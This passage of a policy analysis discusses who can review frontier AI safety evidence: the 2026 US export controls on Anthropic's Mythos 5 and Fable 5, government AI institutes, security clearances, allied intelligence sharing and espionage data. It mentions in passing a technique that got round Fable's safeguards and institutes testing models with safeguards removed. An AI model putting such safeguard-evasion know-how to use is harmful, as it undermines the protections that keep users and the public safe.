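The letter's legal basis was uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter cited two powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technology and one to stop diversion to foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before. The second is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

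The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Fable users get answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights. The Harvard Law Review essay says the department might reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train an imitation, but considers this a stretch under the existing rules. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

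In a June 18 letter, members of Congress also asked about the legal basis for the restrictions, specifically whether the Commerce Department had followed the consultation and public notice rules for controlling a new technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the restrictions.

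#### How it ended

The government backed down in two steps. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable, according to Mayer Brown. So for a few days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable, the version with more safeguards.

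On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

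None of these changes involved checking anyone's nationality or background. Anthropic's tests also showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. On this evidence, the problem lay in Fable's safeguards, and excluding foreign staff would have done little to fix it.

No court ruled on the department's powers, because Legion LegalTech dropped its case once access returned. The department could do the same again. Its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He said companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

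### The case for exclusion

Supporters of excluding foreign nationals worry mainly about espionage, since a single thief could steal a model's weights. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting off foreign spies. It quotes the head of Strider, a security intelligence company, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

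Vetting is also less reliable when a person has spent much of their life in a country that won't cooperate with investigators. American investigators can't easily interview a researcher's former neighbours in Shenzhen or check her bank records there. Ross McKinney of the Association of American Medical Colleges told Bloomberg that associates in China had instructed some scientists to hide their connections to the country. A questionnaire does little to catch someone who has been coached to lie on it. China's intelligence law also requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so even an honest researcher might come under pressure through relatives.

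A ban would exclude thousands of honest people to stop a few spies, although it is simple to apply. Kraus argues that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets and that companies can reduce the danger with better cybersecurity and vetting. Researchers turned away by American companies could also take their skills to a competitor, perhaps in China.

Kraus adds that China is already close behind in AI and has limited gains to make from copying American methods. This is less reassuring about safety evidence than about training methods, because a government whose own models were nearly as good could still use an incident log to attack an American model.

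### Vetting people according to their access

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to judge individuals instead of banning nationalities. Defence contractors and chip makers have long used technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Under such a plan, an AI company would need to log its models' prompts and outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

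They propose that vetting should become stricter as a person's access becomes more dangerous:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people.
- People who use unreleased models or run tests involving cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would also face questions about their travel, finances and contacts in countries of concern.
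- The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

The proposal covers employees, but it would also suit outside reviewers with employee-like access, most of whom would fall into the middle group. A company could use it without a government sponsor or a facility clearance, but it would not make non-citizens eligible to read classified information.

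California law is one obstacle to checking researchers for foreign influence. An employer there that hires a firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate that companies avoid these checks because they don't want to show a suspected spy what they have found. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that federal agencies do the sensitive checks under NSPM-11 and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but a researcher who lost access might never learn why.

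The contact questions could also turn into a nationality test. The arms-export rules they are modeled on treat continuing contact with a country's nationals as a warning sign, and almost every Chinese researcher who calls home would have such contact. The system's fairness would depend on how sensibly those calls were judged.

Individual vetting would not make everyone eligible for every job either. US policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for military technical data, and a company can't always predict when a model will produce such data. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw out weapons information. That work would include some of the tests for which outside reviewers are most useful, though the excluded researchers could still study deception, monitoring or other risks.

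### Faster citizenship

The government could also help foreign experts become citizens sooner. Current law lets people naturalise after one year's residence if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence, but only five people a year can do so. Congress would have to raise that limit to make much difference to the supply of reviewers. The United States has trusted foreign scientists with secret work before. Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 but did not become an American citizen until 1944.

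For many researchers, the longest wait is for the green card that comes before citizenship. Kraus notes that under President Trump's proposed Gold Card, applicants would pay $1 million for faster approval, but Indian and Chinese applicants might still wait years because of per-country limits. Few evaluators at nonprofits could pay the fee.

Faster citizenship would add fewer reviewers than might be expected. If the share of foreign-born or foreign-educated experts with citizenship rose from about 30% to half, the middle estimate of the pool would grow from 135 people to 176. Raising willingness from 30% to 45% instead would increase it to about 203. New citizens would still have relatives abroad and face questions about foreign influence. Even if a contractor sponsored them for a Top Secret clearance on the day they took the oath, they would wait an average of eight months for it.

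## Cleared staff at government AI institutes

A government can avoid most of the difficulties of clearing outsiders by using its own employees. A civil servant has a sponsor from the first day, doesn't need a private employer that holds a facility clearance, and can go through vetting long before a new model appears. The public then relies on officials to examine evidence that only cleared people can see.

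Britain and the United States both set up institutes for this kind of work in November 2023. UK AISI has since become much larger and better funded than its US counterpart, CAISI. In 2026, CAISI lost directors and much of its freedom to publish.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the government's science and technology department and has no power to regulate companies. Many of its staff don't need a high clearance. According to its careers page, vetting varies by role and some roles require none. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Candidates for SC usually need at least two years' recent residence in Britain, rather than the five that officials often expect elsewhere.

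The rules are stricter for work on weapons. UK AISI's *Research Scientist*, a job notice for a specialist in chemical and biological risks, requires DV, which the successful candidate must keep to stay in the job. The institute also restricts which nationalities can apply. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a notice for a researcher to track AI progress, requires SC and a willingness to undergo DV later. It offers up to £145,000, more than half of it an allowance for scarce technical skills.

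UK AISI has close links with the intelligence agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Anthropic's Mythos through UK AISI.

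Estimates of UK AISI's budget depend on how one counts CAISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 8 (ABC News, 2026), puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. That implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer includes a government loan that brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much funding, or a little under $90 million, and more than three times as many staff.

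#### Where secret expertise comes in

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute's 2025 name change, explains why evaluators need secret information but does not name a test that used it. Before designing a test, staff try to work out how a model could lead to real harm, including who the attacker might be and which steps the model would make easier. They write that this often requires "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm" and about the people who might follow them.

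Suppose intelligence reports show that terrorist groups can usually get the ingredients for a chemical weapon but fail at one stage of production. A good test would concentrate on that stage. An evaluator who hadn't seen the reports might spread the questions evenly over the whole process, and a model that was dangerously good at that stage could still get a low average score.

The clearest public example of a test that depended on classified expertise is still the US test in which NNSA specialists questioned Claude about nuclear weapons. UK AISI probably does similar work through its chemical and biological post, since the duties include setting risk thresholds and the holder must have DV clearance.

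### CAISSI's agreements and cleared staff

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has voluntary testing agreements with five major labs, by The Decoder's count. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

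NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which testers need for classified questions because typing one into a model on a company's ordinary servers would expose it.

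But CAISSI doesn't appear to lead the classified work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, and to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy Departments.

The unit is small, but Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's language models, as its head of AI safety. The number of cleared staff does not seem to be public. Job notices show only that some posts require a clearance.

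| Post | Clearance required |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, chemical and biological research scientist | DV, which the candidate can obtain after being chosen |
| UK AISI, strategic awareness research scientist | SC, and willingness to undergo DV |
| CAISSI, senior cyber specialist | Current Top Secret clearance with SCI access |
| CAISSI, chemical and biological lead | Current Top Secret clearance with SCI access |

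Because CAISSI requires a current clearance for its most sensitive posts, it can consider only people who already have one, whereas UK AISI can choose the best chemist and then have her vetted. According to the notice for the chemical and biological lead, published when the unit was called CAISI, the requirement exists because the work needs immediate access to classified intelligence. That is understandable given how long American clearances take, but it favours former soldiers and intelligence officers over academics. NIST advertised the cyber post under special hiring powers for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", and the clearance requirement must make the shortage worse.

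Even CAISI posts with less sensitive duties can be closed to non-citizens. A job notice from NIST (2025) for an AI research scientist required US citizenship, so an Indian machine learning expert could apply for a technical post at UK AISI but not for that one. According to NIST, CAISI also offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, which might be open to some people who can't become federal employees.

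### How CAISSI lost independence in 2026

#### Three leaders in four months

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on April 23 that the administration no longer wanted Collin Burns as director. Burns had been in charge for four days. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic (Khanna, 2026).

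Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's letter says in one place that he resigned and in another that he was ousted, so it is unclear whether he left voluntarily. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the unit's acting head, and it still had no permanent leader in November.

The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the three new testing agreements within a week of publishing it. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported an error message where the page had been. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended.

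#### The halt to public reports

In June the White House told the unit to stop publishing its reports on AI models while officials implemented Executive Order 14409. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on June 9, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The unit was expected to continue testing models for the government. Officials reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

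Such worries could justify leaving some details out of a report, since a precise account of what a model can do might help an attacker choose which model to use. But they don't justify withholding the whole report if most of it is harmless.

The halt was also incomplete, so the Associated Press's statement that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated July 8. Two weeks later the unit published a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The halt seems to have applied to American models, the ones that American reviewers most need to know about.

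Members of both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), dated June 26, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the unit publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and companies. On August 13 Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify by September 1 the dismissals, the deleted web page and the halt. He also complained that the unit had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told it to study them.

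#### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

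On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who asked not to be named. This report and the account of a transfer may describe the same arrangement, but an informal request leaves less of a record than a transfer and makes it harder to tell who gave an order.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Transformer reports that CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it in June, but that its results had little effect on the decision.

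Influence over policy won't help the public much if nobody outside government can read the testers' findings. Under the October plan, the testers would report to Cairncross, whom The Wall Street Journal named as one of the officials who had ordered them to stop publishing.

### The NSA's growing role

An intelligence agency now also does part of the work. In May, the Commerce Department and the spy agencies were arguing over who should test models, and the White House appeared to favour the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Executive Order 14409 then gave the NSA the lead in deciding which models are covered frontier models. Some officials complained that the order gave others work that CAISI was already doing.

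In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that such access could range from using a model over the internet to running a copy on a government network. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

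The White House has told developers that the voluntary programme will exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. The work is therefore roughly divided between the NSA, which assesses closed American models in secret, and CAISI, which publishes reports on open Chinese ones.

The NSA also has a use for the capabilities it is testing. According to a New York Times report that Defense One cites, the agency is experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA's experience of breaking into foreign computers helps it judge how good a model's attacks are. But it might prefer a model to stay dangerous, or want early use of one that a cautious reviewer would hold back. There is no evidence that these interests have affected a decision, though the public would be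 unlikely to find any when the benchmark is classified.

In October President Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on AI. CAISI still has a role in the testing framework, but the senior officials around it now come mostly from intelligence, cybersecurity and the White House.

### What each institute publishes now

UK AISI still publishes results for named models, including its findings on the hacking abilities of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it tested on both short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. It also publishes a report on trends in frontier AI and gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. Developers also publish some of its findings on American models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several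 weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

CAISSI now publishes mostly guidance. On November 24 it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments until February 22 on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) CAISSI has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In early December the latest model assessment on NIST's list of updates was still the July report on Kimi K3.

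That report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows how much an institute can reveal when it is allowed to. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes also explain the test's limits, such as the fact that no one was defending the network.

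Outsiders can check part of this work. ExploitBench, one of the tests, is public, so a university with enough computing power could download Kimi K3 and repeat that test. The university could not repeat the comparison with the American models, because the institutes tested those with their safeguards switched off and the companies don't release such versions to the public.

CAISSI also helps private companies make tests. On October 28 Scale AI, which builds evaluations for companies and governments, released a 600-question chemistry test that it had developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale tried the questions on about 30 models. The best models were right about 67% of the time, and models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale keeps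 the test data private so that developers can't train models on it, but this also stops other researchers from checking the questions.

The NSA publishes no scores from its benchmark.

### Whether institute staff can replace outside reviewers

This arrangement has several advantages. Institute staff have already tested unreleased models without safeguards, and developers seem willing to keep supplying such models. Staff with the right clearances can compare the results with classified intelligence. Taxpayers pay their salaries, so staff don't depend on contracts from developers.

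Cleared staff could also finish two of the three levels of testing in UK AISI's early plan within the 30-day window. The first, a quick automated check, would take one to two weeks. The second, a fuller examination with some manual work, would take another one to two weeks, so both would take at most 28 days. The third and deepest level, which can involve experiments with human volunteers and take several more weeks, would overrun.

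Government funding does not make the staff fully independent of developers. Both institutes rely on voluntary access, and a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model. CAISI has a further conflict of interest because its official duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty may make it reluctant to embarrass American developers.

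Dependence on politicians is a more serious problem. In 2026 the White House showed that it could remove CAISSI's director and stop its reports within a few months, without changing any law. UK AISI has had no comparable crisis, but it answers to ministers and advertises its "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. That closeness gets its advice heard, but would offer little protection if a future prime minister wanted a report kept quiet, perhaps because the developer had promised to build a data centre in Britain.

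Congress could make CAISI harder to abolish. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would set out CAISI's duties in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Staff would still need permission to publish unless the law also required them to publish.

Even an honest and well-protected institute can't let the public check conclusions that rest on classified evidence. Suppose it announces that a model gives terrorists no significant help with chemical weapons, and that the reasons are secret. The institute may be right, but nobody outside can tell whether it used a good test or a sensible definition of "significant", so the public has to trust the government instead of the company. Other cleared officials could check the work, but the public would have to take their word too.

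The institutes also cover only part of what outside reviewers do. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. UK AISI studies a wider range, including models that act on their own, but *Early lessons* is about testing models and covers little about whether a company's managers ignore warnings or its monitoring has gaps. An official team would also have needed the government's permission to publish an analysis like the one METR and Redwood Research wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

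Cleared staff are therefore a good substitute for cleared outsiders on a narrow set of questions, mainly those that require intelligence about attackers or weapons. For most other safety evidence, outsiders don't need a clearance, and replacing them with officials would mean losing the public report.

METR and CAISI could also work together without clearing anyone new. METR could test a model's hacking skills with its own unclassified tasks and send the transcripts to CAISI, where cleared staff would judge whether the model had gone beyond what known attackers can already do. METR could publish its own results either way, but it might never learn CAISI's judgment, because the government could classify it.

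## Recognition of clearances between the US, the UK and their allies

The United States could find more cleared reviewers among people its allies have already vetted. A British biologist with Developed Vetting (DV), for example, has passed checks much like those for an American Top Secret clearance.

Using clearances from allied countries would take several separate decisions. A directive governs when US agencies accept each other's clearances, which is called reciprocity. Security agreements between countries let each government vouch for its own people. Neither the directive nor these agreements authorize anyone to share a particular document with a particular country.

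### Reciprocity among US agencies

In 2018, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications*, usually known as Security Executive Agent Directive 7. It requires an agency to accept another agency's investigation and clearance decision at the same or a higher level. The agency has five business days to decide, and normally can't ask for a new questionnaire or reopen the old case.

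The exceptions are broad. An agency can refuse if the last investigation is more than seven years old, if new information raises doubts, or if the clearance is interim. It can also require a polygraph, and the time this takes doesn't count towards the five days. A reviewer moving from the Energy Department to the NSA could therefore get preliminary approval within a week and still wait much longer to start work.

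The rule for visits is less strict. If a reviewer has active access at one agency, another must accept it for meetings and information exchanges, no matter how old the investigation is. A biologist working for the Energy Department could attend a classified NSA briefing if the NSA agreed that she had a need to know.

Nobody knows how often agencies honour the directive. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) found the government's figures inconsistent and incomplete, and two of the five agencies it examined had not reported their refusals. Of 31 agencies surveyed, 28 said that computer systems sometimes lacked the information needed for a decision, so the problem is clearly common, although the sample was not representative. The Defense Department's two-day average covers only transfers within the department, which are the easiest cases.

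*Security Clearance Reciprocity*, a paper by INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and officials, argues that the directive leaves agencies too much room for interpretation. Some intelligence agencies refuse a transfer because a reinvestigation is under way, even if it has found no problems.

### Security agreements between governments

In a bilateral security agreement, each government promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own. The main agreement between the US and the UK dates from April 14, 1961. In a diplomatic note published by the UK government, the US accepts that employees with British clearances "may be given access" to classified American defence equipment and technical data under that agreement.

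These agreements set out how a recipient must protect information that the other government has chosen to send. According to the eCFR, they don't commit either government to share anything, and they don't authorise the release of any document.

Under the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), a guide for security officials, an SC clearance covers allies' information up to Secret, and a DV clearance covers Top Secret. As with domestic work, British officials won't vet someone just in case an ally wants her. Access to intelligence compartments needs separate confirmation. On the National Defense University's *UK Clearance Passing Details*, a form for British visitors, the clearance office can confirm access only to certain standard compartments, and whoever controls any other compartment must confirm access to it.

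The guide lists British agreements with eight countries, including France, Germany and Japan, but the list is incomplete because it omits the 1961 agreement with the United States. The US government doesn't publish a list, since some of its partners want their agreements kept confidential.

### The "no foreign nationals" marking

The decision to clear a person is separate from the decision about which countries should have the information, which is recorded in a release marking. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines the markings for American intelligence.

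| Marking | What it means for a British reviewer |
|---|---|
| NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") | No access unless the agency that produced the information consents |
| REL TO, followed by a list of countries | Access is possible if Britain is on the list |
| DISPLAY ONLY, followed by a list of countries | If Britain is on the list, she can see the information but can't keep a copy |
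| RELIDO | A designated disclosure official may decide; the marking itself permits nothing |

Americans with the right clearance and a need to know can read a report marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals), but British officials can't, even senior ones with Developed Vetting (DV). DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* says that green card holders can't see NOFORN material either. If one paragraph of a test report is NOFORN, the whole report carries that marking, although officials could release the other paragraphs separately. The marking can also go on unclassified intelligence.

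The NOFORN marking is mainly for intelligence. *PGI 204.402*, a guide for Defense Department contracting staff, forbids it on the department's other information, except naval nuclear propulsion data and one policy document. A Secret-level test of how a model handles military supply records should therefore not be marked NOFORN, but an official would still have to approve its release to a British reviewer.

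### A British reviewer and an American test result

Suppose an American developer has run a biology test for a US agency using questions drawn from a Secret intelligence report. The agency wants a second opinion from a British citizen with DV clearance who works for an evaluation company in London.

#### Certification and the visit request

Under a Defense Department directive, DoD (2005), foreign nationals can't see classified information at the department's sites or its contractors' unless their government sponsors them and gives the United States a security assurance, which certifies their clearance. For a British expert, her company's security officer fills in a visit request, British officials check it, and the British embassy normally passes it to the US government. A small nonprofit without a facility clearance may have no security officer.

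British contractors should generally apply 20 working days before a visit. If the contractor in the earlier example applied on January 4, 2027, when her 30-day window opens, she could expect to arrive on about February 1, two days before it closes. Americans visiting the UK may have to wait longer. DCSA's *Instructions for United Kingdom (UK) Request for Visit (RFV) Form* allows five business days for American processing and another 35 calendar days for British processing, with a minimum of ten business days in an emergency.

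#### The release decision

US officials then decide whether she can see this particular result. DSCU (2024), the Defense Department's university for security cooperation, teaches that access must be in the interest of the United States and that the recipient must be able and willing to protect the information. Officials can still refuse access when both conditions are met.

If the intelligence report is NOFORN, the agency that wrote it must consent before the expert can see it, even if the agency that ordered the test wants her involved. Working for a private employer may also complicate her access, because *ICD 403*, ODNI's directive on disclosing intelligence abroad, mainly covers foreign governments and international organisations, and generally doesn't count contractors with no link to a state as "foreign entities". A UK AISI official would fit the procedure better.

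The US government can approve a reviewer's visit, refuse it, or decline to decide because the visit doesn't support a US programme. After a refusal, the developer can still meet the reviewer but can discuss only public information. An approval specifies what she may see, but the eCFR forbids the developer to tell her the limits. She might therefore finish her review without knowing that officials had put half the questions off limits, and she could easily trust the result too much.

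#### Export rules and the developer's consent

If a developer itself wants to hire an outside expert for commercial work involving export-controlled information, it needs an export authorisation for her even if the host government has approved her visit. If that government declines to decide on the visit, she can come only if Britain has vouched for her and the developer has the necessary export authorisation.

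Finally, the developer must agree to the visit, because the eCFR allows a contractor to turn away a foreign visitor even after the government has approved the visit. A reviewer who is admitted normally can't take custody of classified documents, so she would have to do most of her work on site.

#### Where the process most often fails

No public figures show where these requests fail. If a UK AISI official's request fails, it is probably at the release decision, because an agency must decide document by document and has no duty to approve release. Certifying a current DV clearance is routine by comparison. An independent evaluator's request may fail earlier because the evaluator lacks a government sponsor. If the test result is unclassified, the main obstacle is likely to be getting the developer's consent.

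### What the institutes have shared

The publicly documented joint testing by the US and the UK is unclassified. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, which committed their institutes to run at least one joint test of a public model and to consider exchanging staff. UK AISI later reported that joint testing had begun.

In late 2024 the institutes published joint evaluations of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers had voluntarily let them test the models before release. The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested the strength of Claude's safeguards. They did not need the developer's permission for their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, because anyone could download the model. It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum covered that assessment too.

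None of these publications reports an exchange of classified material. Officials could have exchanged some privately, but the joint reports aren't evidence that a British clearance gives a reviewer access to classified American tests.

Australia and Canada have also joined in testing. Both belong to an international network of government AI institutes, whose members jointly tested AI agents in 2025. The published results don't depend on classified information. New Zealand isn't a member of the network, and there is no public record of it testing a frontier model jointly with the United States.

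Australia, Canada and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States and Britain in the "Five Eyes" partnership, which grew out of a 1946 agreement on intercepted communications. US agencies can mark a report for release to all five members at once, so the partnership offers an existing way to share AI test results. But membership doesn't guarantee access. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons, and the United States cut off much of the intelligence it had been supplying, even though New Zealand's vetting was no worse than before.

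### The AUKUS export exemptions

AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, is the best recent example of allies making it easier to share sensitive technology. It is known mainly for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers AI.

In April 2024 the US Commerce Department removed many licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia. From September 1 that year, the State Department let approved organisations in the three countries exchange many defence goods, services and technical data without a licence for each transfer. Companies benefited most because a government could check an organisation once instead of checking every shipment. A similar arrangement for AI evaluators would remove a lot of paperwork.

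The exemptions did not cover the most sensitive technologies, which remained on an exclusion list. Classified transfers still had to follow the industrial security rules, so recipients had to have clearances and a need to know, and no government had to release anything. An earlier US-UK defence trade agreement had similar limits. The UK government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) describes an approved community whose members still had to have security accreditation and, where appropriate, a need to know.

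Even in the submarine programme shared by Australia, the UK and the US, each country controls its own secrets. The treaty, published in the UK government's *UK Australia USA Agreement Exchange Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024), lets a country share information if it decides that doing so poses no unreasonable risk to its defence. An earlier version, described in Security & Defence PLuS's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement (ENNPIA)* (2022), barred members from passing on another member's information without permission.

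The exemptions also did not protect British AI reviewers in June 2026, when the licence requirement for two Anthropic models covered UK AISI along with everyone else abroad. An AI version of the exemptions would need to specify whether approved evaluators keep their access when the US government imposes an emergency control. They should keep it, at least for testing the safeguards that caused the alarm.

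### A common pool of cleared reviewers

A pool of reviewers shared by several allies would help most in subjects with few experts. The illustrative middle estimate for the United States included only about 13 people who could get a clearance and know enough virology to judge a biology test, so even five more from Britain, Canada and Australia would be useful. A foreign reviewer would also face less pressure from the White House, and could question the NSA's benchmark without risking a career in the United States.

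#### Originator control

The agency that produced a secret decides who else can see it, which would limit any pool of reviewers. If reviewers used British, American and Australian intelligence in one report, they would need consent from all three governments to publish anything that revealed it, and a single refusal could delay the report.

Governments take seriously the principle that intelligence from an ally should not be disclosed without that ally's consent. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London published seven paragraphs summarising what the CIA had told British intelligence about its treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident and former Guantánamo detainee. An American court had already described his treatment publicly, but the White House warned that the decision would complicate intelligence sharing. Parliament restricted such disclosures in 2013.

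#### Differing vetting standards

The countries vet people differently. The NSA usually requires a polygraph, while British vetting generally doesn't. Britain also clears some foreign residents, but a pool of reviewers could not accept them all automatically because, according to the British guide, third-country nationals usually need an ally's written approval to see that ally's Confidential or Secret information.

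According to the guide, Top Secret access is expected to be limited to people whose only nationality is that of one of the two countries. A British researcher who also has a Canadian passport might therefore be refused, although an American with a second passport can read even NOFORN documents. Common standards could fix some of this, but US agencies' trouble accepting each other's clearances suggests it would take years.

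#### The countries left out

A pool of reviewers limited to the Five Eyes would exclude governments with a strong interest in the results. The European Union regulates the developers of general-purpose models, and its officials can't easily rely on secret conclusions from reviewers they didn't choose. Japan and South Korea also use American models widely and would suffer from the same cyberattacks.

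The main reason to exclude allies such as Japan and South Korea is that each extra country adds people who might leak the safety evidence and a government that might use it for its own hacking or weapons research. A lack of security agreements is a lesser reason. Britain has agreements with Japan and several EU members, and in 2025 Japan began using a new clearance system that covers private companies' staff. An American agency could also name Japan or South Korea on a release marking.

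The pool could start with tests that agencies write for sharing. Officials would settle the release marking before anyone ran a test, and put any NOFORN questions in a separate annex. Reviewers from all the listed countries could then check the same questions and results. The annex would still need American reviewers, and the main report should list the annex so that nobody mistakes a partial review for a complete one.

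A simpler scheme for unclassified evidence could include the other countries. Hurel and colleagues found that evaluation methods are discussed internationally but not always shared. They proposed common access levels that developers and evaluators could use across borders. A Japanese or French evaluator could work under such a scheme if export rules allowed it.

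## Do background investigations predict or prevent leaks?

Any pool of cleared reviewers, national or shared, depends on vetting to keep out people who would leak. A clearance could reduce leaks in three ways. Investigators may screen out risky people, the threat of prison may deter those who get through, and later checks may catch leakers before they do much damage. The evidence for all three is thin and mostly concerns spies. An AI company may be just as worried about a reviewer who talks to a journalist or a competitor.

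### American spies since 1947

The best evidence comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after a Navy spy ring embarrassed it. The centre keeps a database of Americans known to have spied, drawn mainly from press reports, court papers and books. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses this database and covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers only the first 150 cases but discusses vetting in more detail.

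Of the 209 offenders, 138 held a clearance when they began, 62 held none, and the status of nine is unknown. Screening didn't stop the 138 from offending. But people with access to secrets have the most to sell, so the figure doesn't show that clearances are useless. Some of the 62 without a clearance had other ways to get secrets, as 21 had an accomplice with access and ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job.

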